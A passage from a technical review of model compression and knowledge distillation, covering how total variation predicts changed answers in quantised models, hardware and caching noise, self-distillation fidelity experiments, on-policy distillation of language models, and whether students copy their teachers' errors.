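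Passing an equivalence test would not show that the compressed model behaves like the original, either, because the test compares only net accuracy. A model with a churn of 14 per cent could pass with a margin of 2 points if its gains and losses nearly balance and the benchmark has enough items.

### From shifted probabilities to changed answers

Compression shifts a model's probabilities on almost every input, but only some shifts change the answer. Felicio looked for a summary of these shifts that predicts the share of changed answers, where a "flip" is a change in the most probable next token. Total variation predicted it best. For two distributions p and q, it is half the sum of the absolute differences:

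TV(p, q) = ½ Σⱼ |pⱼ − qⱼ|

If the original model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and the compressed model gives them 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10, the total variation is 0.06. Six per cent of the probability has moved from the first token to the second, which is enough here to change the top token.

Across the 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of changed top tokens was typically 1.05 times the average total variation, and between 0.89 and 1.29 times for 95 per cent of the copies. An average total variation of 0.05 therefore means that roughly one top token in 20 has changed.

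A simplified case with only two possible tokens shows why the ratio is close to one. Suppose compression moves an amount s of probability from one token to the other at every position, so the total variation is s. The lead of the top token then changes by 2s, and only positions with a lead below 2s can get a new top token. If leads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, these make up a share 2s of all positions. Half the shifts favour the token already ahead and leave it on top, so the top token changes at a share s of positions, which equals the total variation.

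In real models the leads are not evenly spread, and some of the probability moves between tokens that were never close to being the most probable. Felicio found that these two departures largely offset each other. The near-equality therefore comes from how compression usually disturbs these models, not from the definition of total variation.

When shifts are small, doubling them doubles the number of changed tokens but quadruples the KL divergence, so the number of changed tokens is proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Within one model and one body of text, this relation held well across nine kinds of disturbance, including quantisation, pruning and removing layers.

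The relationship between mean KL divergence and changed answers does not hold across different texts, because reports average the divergence over all tokens before taking any square root. Suppose the divergence is 0.01 at every token of a news article, while in a worked mathematics problem it is 0.25 at one token in 25 and zero at the others. The mean is 0.01 for both. But the mean of the tokens' square roots, which tracks changed answers much better, is 0.10 for the article and 0.02 for the problem. The same reported divergence would then go with about five times as many changed tokens in the article as in the problem.

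Felicio found a less extreme difference of this kind in real text. On GSM8K, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, while in ordinary prose the divergence is spread more evenly. This explains most of the fourfold variation in the number of changed tokens per unit of √KL.

Comparing KL divergence figures from different reports can rank compressed models in the wrong order. Felicio took pairs of altered copies, measured on different models and texts, whose rates of changed tokens differed by at least 10 per cent. The copy with more changed tokens had the lower KL divergence in 10.8 per cent of these pairs, and the lower total variation in 1.3 per cent. Within one model and text, both measures almost always ranked the copies correctly, which fits the rank correlation of 0.98 that Dutta and colleagues found between KL divergence and churn on MMLU.

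Total variation has limits too. On computer code, the ratio fell to 0.91 for one model that Felicio had not used in developing the method. The number of changed tokens also does not measure how much harm they do. Felicio pruned the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 by two methods until each copy had a KL divergence of 0.10 from the original on GSM8K. The two copies had nearly the same share of changed tokens, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. Felicio did not test distillation, so the one-to-one rule may not hold for a student trained separately.

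### Changes that do not come from compression

Rababah and colleagues measured joint correctness, which they call correctness agreement, in four language models at precisions from 8 bits down to 2. It changed little over most of that range. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC, a set of school science questions, it was 62.0 per cent at 8 bits, 61.9 per cent in the better of two 4-bit formats and 59.3 per cent at 2 bits. The drop at 2 bits was larger for Llama 3.2 3B, from 57.3 per cent at 8 and 4 bits to 50.2 per cent.

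Agreement varied much more between benchmarks. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible continuation of a passage, Cohen's kappa between the original and quantised versions was at least 0.64 for every model and precision. On Winogrande, a set of two-option pronoun puzzles, it never exceeded 0.164. Vicuna 7B and its 6-bit version both scored 52 per cent on Winogrande, but they were both right on only 29.4 per cent of the puzzles, so their churn was 45 per cent. A score of 52 per cent is close to what guessing would produce, and small disturbances can easily change answers that are near-guesses.

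Rounding is unlikely to account for all of this. On ARC, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B drops from 81.1 per cent to 64.2 per cent at 8 bits, then stays almost level down to 3 bits. Vicuna's accuracy rises by more than 10 points at 8 bits, then also stays nearly level. If rounding had caused these changes, further rounding would probably have had a larger effect. It is more likely that the researchers ran or scored the originals differently from the quantised versions, though they do not report doing so. Their comparisons among quantised versions are therefore more informative than their comparisons with the originals.

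The scoring method alone can produce effects this large. Singh rescored one uncompressed model's GSM8K outputs, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer, and the measured accuracy rose from 23.2 to 56.6 per cent.

Even when the scoring is identical, a model may answer differently from one run to the next. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order in which it adds numbers slightly affects the sum. That order can depend on the hardware, the software and the number of requests the computer processes together (the batch size). The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied words the model chooses. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65 per cent to 46.64, and the two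 answers diverged from there. Changing the number format can also change the answer. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026), the same model and prompt produced different outputs in two 16-bit formats.

To find out how much of an apparent compression effect is noise of this kind, Blagojevich and Sunderland changed one thing at a time and counted how many choices changed on the same 2,400 questions. The table gives a range where they tested more than one program or format.

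| What changed | Changed answers, 9B model | Changed answers, 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of the server, 16-bit weights | 0 | 0–4 |
| Restart of the server, 4-bit weights | 20 | 4–22 |
| Batch size, from 1 to 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Software that runs the model, 16-bit weights | 6–8 | 13–16 |
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 21–51 | 25–39 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | 139 | 84–136 |

Quantisation to 4 bits clearly exceeds the noise floor, changing four to seven times as many answers as the largest other source of changes. The evidence for an effect at 8 bits is weaker. The gentler of the two 8-bit formats probably has a real but small effect, since it changed 21 and 25 answers, while restarting the 16-bit model under the same software changed none. Restarting the 4-bit version changed about as many answers as this 8-bit format did, so the appropriate noise floor depends on the model, the number format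 and the software. These results come from one type of machine, and most of the restart figures are based on a single repetition.

The noise can be much larger when a model writes a long answer, because one changed token alters everything that follows. Yuan and colleagues ran language models on 12 combinations of graphics chip, number of chips and batch size, always choosing the most probable token. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems from 2024, the accuracy of one 7-billion-weight reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 set-ups. The standard deviation fell to zero when the model calculated with 32-bit numbers. With so few problems, each is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points.

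Caching is another source of noise. When a request begins with text that the server has already processed, the server can reuse the stored results, and this too changes the order of the arithmetic. Patodiya (2026), in *Same Request, Different Answer*, tested this on 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. Without reuse, repeated runs were identical token for token. With reuse, a 16-bit model differed from its uncached run on 37.4 per cent of tasks, and a 4-bit version did so on 82.5 per cent.

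Most of that increase came from the way the software calculates with 4-bit weights. When Patodiya converted the rounded weights back to 16-bit numbers and ran them through the ordinary 16-bit code, the rate fell to 33.4 per cent. A developer who compares one cached run of each model could mistake an effect of the software for an effect of rounding the weights.

Different text does not always mean a different result, though. On 200 GSM8K problems, caching altered 3.5 per cent of the 16-bit model's outputs but did not change whether any answer was correct. On 500 problems with the 4-bit version, it altered 45.4 per cent of the outputs but changed the correctness of only 12 answers, or 2.4 per cent. Dutta and colleagues found churn of 12 to 30 per cent on GSM8K, so caching noise on this scale would explain only a small part of it. A noise floor that counts any change in the text is of little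 use for judging churn, which counts changes in correctness.

### A student in the strict sense

Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, directly compare a distilled student with its teacher, Laya. Laya has 421 million weights, reads a text and a question, and assigns a probability to each of several named options. The researchers deleted 12 of its 28 layers, which changed 44 per cent of its decisions on questions like those in its training data. A short round of distillation from the original reduced the changes to 8.6 per cent. On 800 questions from public benchmarks, unlike anything in Laya's training, distillation reduced the changes only from 62 to 45 per cent.

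Noise is not a plausible explanation for these figures, because rerunning the teacher with other batch sizes changed none of 2,294 decisions. Khan and Tiwari trained the shortened model on labels alone, without the teacher's probabilities, and 9.7 per cent of its decisions on the familiar kind of question differed from the teacher's. Most of the recovery on those questions evidently did not need the teacher's probabilities. The student also inherited its remaining layers from the teacher, so it probably behaves more like the teacher than a student trained from scratch would. The 45 per cent figure should also be read with caution, because Laya itself does little better than chance on those public benchmarks and its answers there may be easy to change.

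The rule about total variation in quantised models may not hold for students. In the same experiments, when Khan and Tiwari rounded Laya's weights, the share of changed decisions was typically 0.92 times the total variation, close to Felicio's figure. When they deleted layers, total variation no longer reliably predicted the share of changed decisions. They tested only one family of small models, on synthetic questions labelled by other language models.

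## Controlled experiments on how closely a student can copy its teacher

The student that Khan and Tiwari distilled had 12 fewer layers than its teacher, so some of its disagreements with the teacher may come from its smaller size. Self-distillation rules this out by giving the student the same architecture as the teacher. A student with the teacher's weights would match it on every input, so any gap that remains after training can't be due to the student's size.

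Stanton and colleagues carried out the founding experiments of this kind in 2021. They trained the students only on the teacher's probabilities, without the true labels, so that matching the teacher would be the only training objective. The networks are tiny by today's standards, but later researchers still use the study's measures and test its explanations.

### Agreement on easy and hard tasks

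A student can copy its teacher closely on an easy task. The researchers trained a teacher, the small image network LeNet-5, on only 200 MNIST digits, which gave it about 85 per cent accuracy. They then trained a student with the same architecture to match the teacher's outputs on the 60,000 MNIST training images and up to about 700,000 other images of handwritten characters. With enough of these images, the two networks agreed on more than 99 per cent of the test set. Since the teacher was wrong on about 15 per cent of the test set, the student must have copied nearly all of its mistakes.

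Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The researchers used ResNets for this test, a common family of image networks whose names include the number of layers. Some of the teachers were ensembles, groups of networks whose predicted probabilities are averaged. In every row of the table, the student has the same architecture as the teacher, or as each member of the ensemble.

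| Teacher | Task | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|
| One LeNet-5 | Handwritten digits | over 99% |
| One ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 77% |
| Five ResNet-56 networks | CIFAR-100 | 86% at best |
| One ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 85.5% |
| Five ResNet-50 networks | ImageNet | 88.4% |
| One text network | Film reviews, positive or negative | 86.5% |
| Five text networks | Film reviews, positive or negative | 90.8% |

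Ensembles were easier to copy than single networks, although a single student has less capacity than five networks combined. Stanton and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths the probabilities of unlikely classes. Averaging also cancels out some of the errors peculiar to individual networks, so the ensemble's answers are closer to those any accurate model would give.

### Size, architecture and data

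Self-distillation already makes limited capacity an unlikely cause, but the researchers also tested it directly by giving students more layers than the networks they copied. When the teacher was an ensemble of ResNet-20s, replacing a ResNet-20 student with a ResNet-56 raised agreement by only 2 to 3 points. When the teacher was an ensemble of ResNet-56s, a ResNet-110 student was more accurate than a ResNet-56 student but did not agree with the teacher more often.

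The gap also appears with VGG-16, an older type of image network than ResNet, where agreement between student and teacher on CIFAR-100 never exceeded 85 per cent. Small photographs are unlikely to be the cause, given the results on ImageNet and on film reviews.

Another possibility is that the student saw too few examples of the teacher's behaviour. Many functions can match the teacher on the training images but differ elsewhere, a problem that Stanton and colleagues call identifiability. They tried to solve it by showing the student altered copies of the training images, labelled by the teacher. For the ensemble of five ResNet-56s, ordinary flips and crops gave 84.5 per cent agreement at temperature 4. The best method, which blends pairs of photographs into one image, gave 86 per cent. Random noise and unrelated photographs of house numbers made the students worse.

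The students might also have been distilled on the wrong images. A teacher is usually very confident on images from its own training set, so its outputs there may be a poor guide to its behaviour on new ones. To test this, the researchers split the CIFAR-100 training set in half, trained teachers on one half, and distilled students on that half, the other half or both. Students distilled on images new to the teacher agreed with it more often than students distilled on its own training images, but the highest agreement in the experiment was still only about 85 per cent.

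### Failure to match the teacher on the training images

All these tests measured agreement on new images. Stanton and colleagues also checked whether the students matched their teachers on the images used for distillation, and they often did not. After training on CIFAR-100 and 50,000 synthetic images, a ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on 95 per cent of the training data. When the researchers combined rotations, vertical flips and colour changes, agreement on the training data in self-distillation fell to about 60 per cent.

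But failed optimisation can't be the only cause. With flips and crops alone, ResNet-56 students matched their teachers almost perfectly on the training images, yet in self-distillation they agreed on fewer than 80 per cent of the test images. In that case the training data left the teacher's behaviour on new images undetermined. Adding more varied images narrows the range of functions that fit, but it also makes the teacher harder to match. The combined alterations gave the lowest agreement on the training images, but better agreement on the test images than some milder alterations.

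To isolate the optimisation problem, the researchers trained one ResNet-20 to copy another, a setup in which even flips and crops had left a gap in agreement on the training images. They replaced batch normalisation because it stores statistics that can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. Agreement on the training images was 78.95 per cent after the usual 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and 83.3 per cent after 5,000. The last 4,000 epochs added only about 2 points, so even at a constant rate the student would need more than 30,000 further epochs to reach full agreement. Training with Adam, a widely used alternative to ordinary gradient descent, gave lower agreement.

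The decisive test changed where the student started. Its initial weights were a mixture of the teacher's final weights θ_t and random weights θ_r:

θ_s = λθ_t + (1 − λ)θ_r

Each student's initial weights were the sum of the teacher's weights multiplied by λ and random values multiplied by 1 − λ, so the student started at random with λ = 0 and as an exact copy of the teacher with λ = 1. After the usual training, students with λ up to 0.25 had a loss well above the minimum and disagreed substantially with the teacher. At λ = 0.375, the loss fell to its minimum and agreement jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

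The same loss, data and architecture can therefore produce a near-perfect copy if the student starts close enough to the teacher's final weights. Otherwise, gradient descent settles in a different region, from which small steps no longer lead to the teacher. Starting both networks from the same random weights is not enough. Over ten trials, students that began with the teacher's initial weights reached 77.1 per cent test agreement with the teacher, compared with 77.2 per cent for students that began with fresh random weights, although the first group's internal activations were slightly more like the teacher's.

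This remedy is little use in ordinary distillation, because a smaller student with a different architecture can't start from a mixture that includes the teacher's weights. The exact threshold comes from one small network and may differ in others.

### Students taught by another teacher

Accurate classifiers agree on many images even when neither has copied the other, so Stanton and colleagues also trained a control student. They distilled it by the same procedure from a different, independently trained teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. The control often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own student did.

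Much of the raw agreement must therefore come from ordinary competence at the task. The difference between the two students' rates of agreement with the teacher shows how much is copying of this particular teacher. If the teacher's own student agrees with it on 86 per cent of images and the control on 84 per cent, only the 2-point difference is evidence of specific copying.

As an approximate rule, two separately trained networks disagree about as often as one of them is wrong. This gives a rough estimate of how much self-distillation increases agreement. The ResNet-20 teachers were 70.5 per cent accurate, so a separately trained ResNet-20 should agree with one on about 70 per cent of images. The distilled students agreed with their teachers on 77 per cent. On ImageNet, a single ResNet-50 teacher was 74.8 per cent accurate and its student agreed with it on 85.5 per cent, a larger gain of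 about 11 points.

A simpler control is the same student trained on labels without a teacher. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) makes this comparison for a ResNet-18 student and a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet, and adds a control that received a random signal instead of the teacher's outputs. The table gives the best distilled student and the random control with the lowest divergence. The measure is Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence.

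| Student's training | Disagreement with teacher | Divergence from teacher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 26.4% | 0.260 | 68.0% |
| Labels and teacher | 23.5% | 0.106 | 70.3% |
| Labels and random signal | 27.4% | 0.099 | 67.0% |

Distillation reduced disagreement by only about 3 points, and some of that probably comes from the student's higher accuracy. It reduced the divergence by more than half, but the random signal, which contained nothing about the teacher, reduced it slightly more. The random signal probably made the student less confident, which brought its probabilities closer to the teacher's without making the two choose the same answers. A drop in divergence, like a drop in disagreement, therefore has to be compared with a control before it can count as evidence of copying.

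*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers 30 pairs of teachers and students that classify jets, the sprays of particles produced in high-energy collisions. Compared with training the same student without a teacher, distillation lowered the KL divergence between student and teacher in all 30 pairs, by more than half on average. Distillation also pulled the student towards the teacher's mistakes on jets where the student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, an effect that general competence would not have.

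Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, repeated the self-distillation test with different amounts of training data, using a student trained on labels as the control. The student and teacher never agreed 100 per cent of the time. They do dispute the 2021 account's claim that fidelity and accuracy are only weakly linked, because students that gained more agreement over the control also tended to gain more accuracy.

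### Later explanations of the gap

Average agreement doesn't show whether a student departs from its teacher randomly or consistently. Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, compared the two models' confidence in the teacher's top class, input by input, in more than 20 settings. They found a consistent pattern, which they call exaggeration. In image tasks, the student was often even less confident than the teacher on inputs where the teacher was unsure. On inputs where the teacher was confident, the student was often more confident still in most language tasks. The pattern appeared in self-distillation and even on training data, though there were some exceptions among language students whose architecture differed from the teacher's.

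Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to the order in which gradient descent learns. In linear regression, it learns strong patterns in the data before weak ones. After training for time t, it has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern, where λ now stands for the pattern's strength. Suppose λt is 3 for a strong pattern and 0.3 for a weak one. The teacher learns 95 per cent of the strong pattern and 26 per cent of the weak one. A student that trains on the teacher's outputs for the same time learns the same fractions of what the teacher learned, so it ends with 90 per cent of the strong pattern and 7 per cent of the weak one.

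The researchers proved a general version of this result for linear regression and saw the same tendency in small neural networks. They also gave some CIFAR-100 training images wrong labels, which act as weak patterns because they fit nothing else in the data. The teacher assigned low confidence to those labels, and the student assigned even less.

This explains why the gap has a direction, and it fits the optimisation account because the cause is again gradient descent. But in the linear model, the student would match the teacher if it trained for long enough. The ResNet-20 students that started far from their teacher settled in a separate region of weights, which a linear model can't reproduce. Exaggeration therefore probably explains only part of the gap in deep networks.

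Experiments on networks small enough to analyse neuron by neuron support the optimisation account more directly. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) used teachers with a single hidden layer of 2 to 16 neurons and counted a student as successful only if its loss was practically zero. Students the same size as their teacher often failed because they got stuck in local minima, sets of weights from which every small change increases the loss. In the two-neuron case, for example, both student neurons can align with the same teacher neuron, leaving the other uncopied.

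Success depended strongly on the teacher. Students copied the teacher most often when its neurons responded to very different directions in the input, and least often when its neurons were similar. A student was also more likely to succeed if its initial weights happened to resemble the teacher's, which fits the jump Stanton and colleagues found.

As in the 2021 experiments, switching to Adam did not help. But success rates rose substantially when Sandbrink and colleagues raised the learning rate for the output weights and lowered it for the hidden neurons' biases, the constants added to their inputs. So a practical method may still work even though standard training methods fail. This change has not been tested on a ResNet or a language model.

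Quantisation is the main practical case in which the student does start near its teacher. In *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery*, Xin, Priyadarshi and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of a 49-billion-parameter language model to 4 bits. They then trained one rounded copy on labels and distilled another by training it on the original model's probabilities. On held-out text, the distilled copy's KL divergence from the original was 0.004, compared with 0.311 for the copy trained on labels. Yet the copy trained on labels had the same loss on the labels as the original, 0.408, while the distilled copy's loss was slightly worse, at 0.416.

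Training on labels moved the model far from the teacher without visibly changing the model's loss, so starting near the teacher is not enough to keep a model there.

Rounding errors in the training software can make even an exact copy diverge from its teacher. The slope of the loss should be zero when the two models are identical, but the software subtracts two rounded probabilities and may get a tiny nonzero result. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, started a student as an exact copy of its teacher and trained it with the standard KL loss in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. By the end, the two models' top predictions differed in up to 97 per cent of cases. When they calculated the same loss more accurately, the predictions did not change.

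Much of that drift probably came from the set-up, which combined a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens with a high learning rate and Adam, which rescales its steps so that even tiny slopes can have a large effect. Rounding errors also don't explain the 2021 results well, since students that started close enough to the teacher reached almost perfect agreement with it.

### Language models that learn from their own text

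Language models pose a further difficulty because each token they write becomes part of their next input. A student trained only on the teacher's text never learns how the teacher would continue after one of the student's own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the training text. The teacher assigns a probability to each token in that text. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one. Developers have used the method for recent open models such as Qwen3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

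Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained one reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights under two teachers. One teacher was the same model after further reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The other was a 7-billion-weight model from the student's family, with slightly better scores in mathematics. Under the first teacher, the student closed more than 80 per cent of the gap in accuracy, and the overlap between the student's and teacher's 16 most probable tokens rose from about 72 per cent to more than 91 per cent. Under the larger teacher, the student did not improve and the overlap stagnated.

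This fits the idea that copying works best when the student starts close to its teacher, since the successful teacher's weights came from the student's own. But the teachers also differed in size and in what they had learned, so the test is not clean. Li and colleagues argue that the student had little new to learn from the larger teacher because both had learned from the same data.

Li and colleagues also suggest a cause closer to the one found in 2021. Both teachers scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect one about three times in four, but the larger teacher produced weaker updates, perhaps because its signals for different tokens cancelled out. The researchers did not test this hypothesis.

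Another of their experiments shows that the larger teacher can change a student of this size, so a difference in size does not by itself make a teacher's signal unusable. When they used the reinforcement-trained model as the student, the larger teacher returned it to roughly its performance before that training. The smaller original model had almost the same effect when used as the teacher.

The researchers also improved a different student's starting point by training it on 200,000 answers written by its teacher before switching to on-policy distillation. This student overlapped more with its teacher from the start of on-policy distillation, and its final accuracy was higher than that of a student that skipped the first stage. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) likewise recommends checking the initial overlap before choosing a method, and reports that text the student wrote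 before training is often better to train on than text it writes during training.

The teacher's guidance also becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer. When Li and colleagues let the teacher take over an answer after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 points higher than when the student continued. After 16,000 tokens, the advantage was only 2 points.

High agreement on the student's own text can be a sign of failure. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mismatch Matters* that on-policy distillation raised the share of answers containing repetitive loops from 16.8 to 48.4 per cent. In one such answer, which was worthless, the student wrote the same sentence over and over. Once a sentence has appeared many times, the teacher also predicts another repetition, so the two models agreed on every top token and their median KL divergence fell to 0.0004. Agreement is therefore more informative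 on a fixed body of text than on text the student has written.

On-policy training also has trouble teaching tokens that the student almost never writes. Suppose the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5. If the student gives it 0.1, the average signal in its favour is 0.1 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.16. If the student gives it 0.0002, the signal is only about 0.0016, although the disagreement is much larger. Yu and colleagues measured a median student probability of about 0.0002 for such tokens. Training on the 60 per cent of positions where the models already agreed most raised the student's accuracy in mathematics only from 6.9 to 7.2 per cent, while training on the 20 per cent with the largest mismatch raised it to 14.6 per cent.

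Li and colleagues, by contrast, got nearly the full benefit from tokens that both models already ranked among their most probable. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues selected among the possible tokens at each position, while Yu and colleagues selected positions in the text. Two models can share most of their likely tokens at a position and still give those tokens very different probabilities.

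## Whether closer copying makes a better student

A student that gave its teacher's answer to every question would have the same accuracy as its teacher, so a student can outperform its teacher only by sometimes answering differently. On this view, such differences do no harm, and removing them would also remove one of distillation's benefits.

### The case for differing from the teacher

Some students are much more accurate than their teachers. Lanzillotta and colleagues made a teacher by taking a network trained on a large, general collection of photographs and retraining only its last layer to recognise 196 kinds of car. The teacher was right 55.0 per cent of the time, and a student trained on its outputs was right 73.8 per cent of the time. The two must therefore have given different answers on at least 18.8 per cent of the photographs. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would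 have been no more accurate than the teacher.

Nagarajan and colleagues offer a reason why a student can benefit from differing from its teacher. Their students learned the weak patterns in the data even less well than their teachers did. Many of these patterns are accidents of the training set, such as wrong labels, so learning less of them can improve predictions on new data. They add that this applies to systematic deviations from the teacher and that arbitrary ones may hurt. A student would also lose a weak pattern that was real but rare.

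A theorem in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) makes the student's improvement at least as large as its distance from the teacher. For models that predict a number, it states that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

Each model's error is its average squared difference from the truth, and the misfit is the average squared difference between student and teacher. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.07.

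The reason is geometric. Suppose each possible model is a point, and training moves the student to the reachable point nearest the teacher. If the reachable points form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its members) and the truth is among them, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity requirement but adds an error term that has to be small.

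These theorems describe a strong student with a weak teacher, whereas compression usually pairs a weak student with a strong teacher. A small student may be unable to represent the true function, in which case its misfit with the teacher may simply be lost ability. The theorems also define misfit as the difference that remains when the student is as close to the teacher as it can get. They don't show any benefit from differences that arise because training failed to reach that point, which is the kind Stanton and colleagues found in self-distillation.

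The arithmetic behind the objection is correct, but it proves less than it seems to, because a student can be more accurate overall and still get many questions wrong that its teacher got right. Anyone relying on tests of the teacher needs to know about those questions.

### Two controls for the teacher's influence

If distillation helps by passing the teacher's knowledge to the student, removing that knowledge should remove the gain. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025, revised 2026) tests this with more than 4,000 trained models, covering nine architectures and seven image, audio and text datasets. Most of the experiments use self-distillation, in which each student starts from the same random weights as its teacher did.

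One control trains on labels alone, from those same starting weights but with the examples in a different order, to measure how much two ordinary training runs agree. The other keeps the distillation loss but replaces the teacher's probabilities with a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. This is the "random signal" in the ImageNet comparison described earlier. The table gives each method's best accuracy across three weightings of the teacher or the uniform target.

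| Task and student | Labels, new order | Distillation | Uniform targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 95.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet with altered training images, ResNet-50 | 64.0% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| Spoken commands, VGGish | 87.0% | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| City sounds, VGGish | 79.5% | 79.6% | 80.8% |
| Shakespeare, next character, Nano-GPT | 57.4% | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 with a ResNet-50 teacher | 68.0% | 70.3% | 68.4% |

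Uniform targets can help because they stop the student from becoming too confident. If w is the weight on the uniform distribution and K the number of classes, the loss is lowest when the student gives the labelled class a probability of 1 − w + w/K and every other class w/K. With ten classes and w = 0.1, those are 0.91 and 0.01. Training on plain labels pushes the labelled class towards a probability of 1, which no finite logits can produce, so its logit keeps moving further ahead of the others, even on mislabelled or unusual examples. With uniform targets, the loss is lowest at a lead of ln 91, or about 4.5, so training stops increasing the lead there. This method is called label smoothing. In a direct test on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary label smoothing gave almost the same results as the control.

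A real teacher's probabilities are also softer than the labels, so distillation brings some of the same benefit. In four of the six rows, the uniform targets raised accuracy more than the teacher did. A gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that a student has learned anything specific to its teacher.

The design puts distillation at a disadvantage in one respect, because the house-number teachers got at least 99.8 per cent of their own training images right, with near-zero training loss. At temperature 1, which the main experiments used, their outputs on those images were nearly identical to the labels, so the student had little else to learn from them. Distillation did better than uniform targets on ImageNet, where the teacher was a well-trained public model with 80.9 per cent accuracy, and on the Shakespeare text.

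### Copying the teacher's errors

Mason-Williams and colleagues also measured where the additional agreement falls. Let A_right be the share of items on which a model agrees with the teacher among those the teacher gets right, and A_wrong the same share among those it gets wrong. The effect of distillation is the difference from a control:

Δ_right = A_right(student) − A_right(control)

Δ_wrong = A_wrong(student) − A_wrong(control)

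Transfer is called negatively asymmetric when the student becomes more like its teacher overall, but agreement rises more where the teacher is wrong (Δ_wrong) than where it is right (Δ_right). On the Shakespeare text, when Nano-GPT learned from a teacher of its own size, agreement rose by up to 10 points where the teacher was wrong and by just over 2 where it was right. For Pico-GPT, a student half as wide, the increases were 6.32 and 1.85 points. Raising the temperature to 4 reduced them to 2.20 and 0.11.

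Agreement rose more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers, and this difference was largest where students copied most. On Tiny ImageNet, distillation from teachers that had memorised their training images barely changed agreement. Training the teachers on randomly altered images prevented memorisation, and agreement on their errors then rose by about 12 points, far more than agreement on their correct answers.

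Suppose a teacher is right on 800 of 1,000 items, and distillation makes the student adopt the teacher's answer on a random fifth of the items where the control disagreed with the teacher.

| | Teacher right (800 items) | Teacher wrong (200 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Control agrees | 720 (90%) | 80 (40%) |
| Distilled student agrees | 736 (92%) | 104 (52%) |
| Increase | 2 points | 12 points |

If the control was right on 40 of the 120 items where it disagreed with a wrong teacher, the student gets a fifth of those 40, or 8, wrong. It gains 16 right answers elsewhere, so its accuracy rises from 76.0 to 76.8 per cent. The transfer counts as strongly asymmetric even though the student copies wrong answers no more readily than right ones and has become more accurate.

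The example shows a weakness in the measure. Competent models already agree on most items that the teacher gets right, so agreement on those items cannot rise much. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that students preferentially copy errors, but their definition does not correct for this limit. The totals published for Pico-GPT are consistent with preferential copying of either errors or correct predictions. If the control agreed with 90 per cent of the teacher's correct predictions, distillation closed about 18 per cent of the remaining gap on correct predictions and 14 per cent of the gap on errors. If the control agreed with 85 per cent, the figures are 12 and 16 per cent.

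It is much more certain that students copy errors at all. The researchers trained a Nano-GPT teacher on text in which they had changed every "the" to "tha", then gave the models prompts ending in "th". The teacher continued with "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times. A student trained with 90 per cent of the weight on the teacher produced "tha" 436 times and "the" 344 times, while a control produced "tha" 106 times and "the" 665 times. When the teacher had only 10 per cent of the weight, the student behaved like the control.

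This follows from the loss, whose slope for an incorrect class at temperature 1 is q − wp, where q is the student's probability, p the teacher's, and w the weight on the teacher. Training therefore raises the student's probability whenever it is below wp. The student also learns from this term that a car looks more like a truck than a carrot, so distillation can't pass on the useful similarities between classes without also passing on some of the teacher's mistakes.

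### Language models that gain accuracy without copying the reasoning

Most of those networks are small, but Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) studied larger ones in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*. Their models came from the Qwen-2.5 and Llama 3 families, with students of 0.5 to 7 billion weights and teachers of up to 14 billion. They tested three distillation methods on 19 tasks: six sets of mathematics problems, eight of commonsense questions and five of written instructions. The smallest Qwen student's average mathematics score was 10.4 points higher with distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while the 7-billion-weight student's was only 0.2 points higher.

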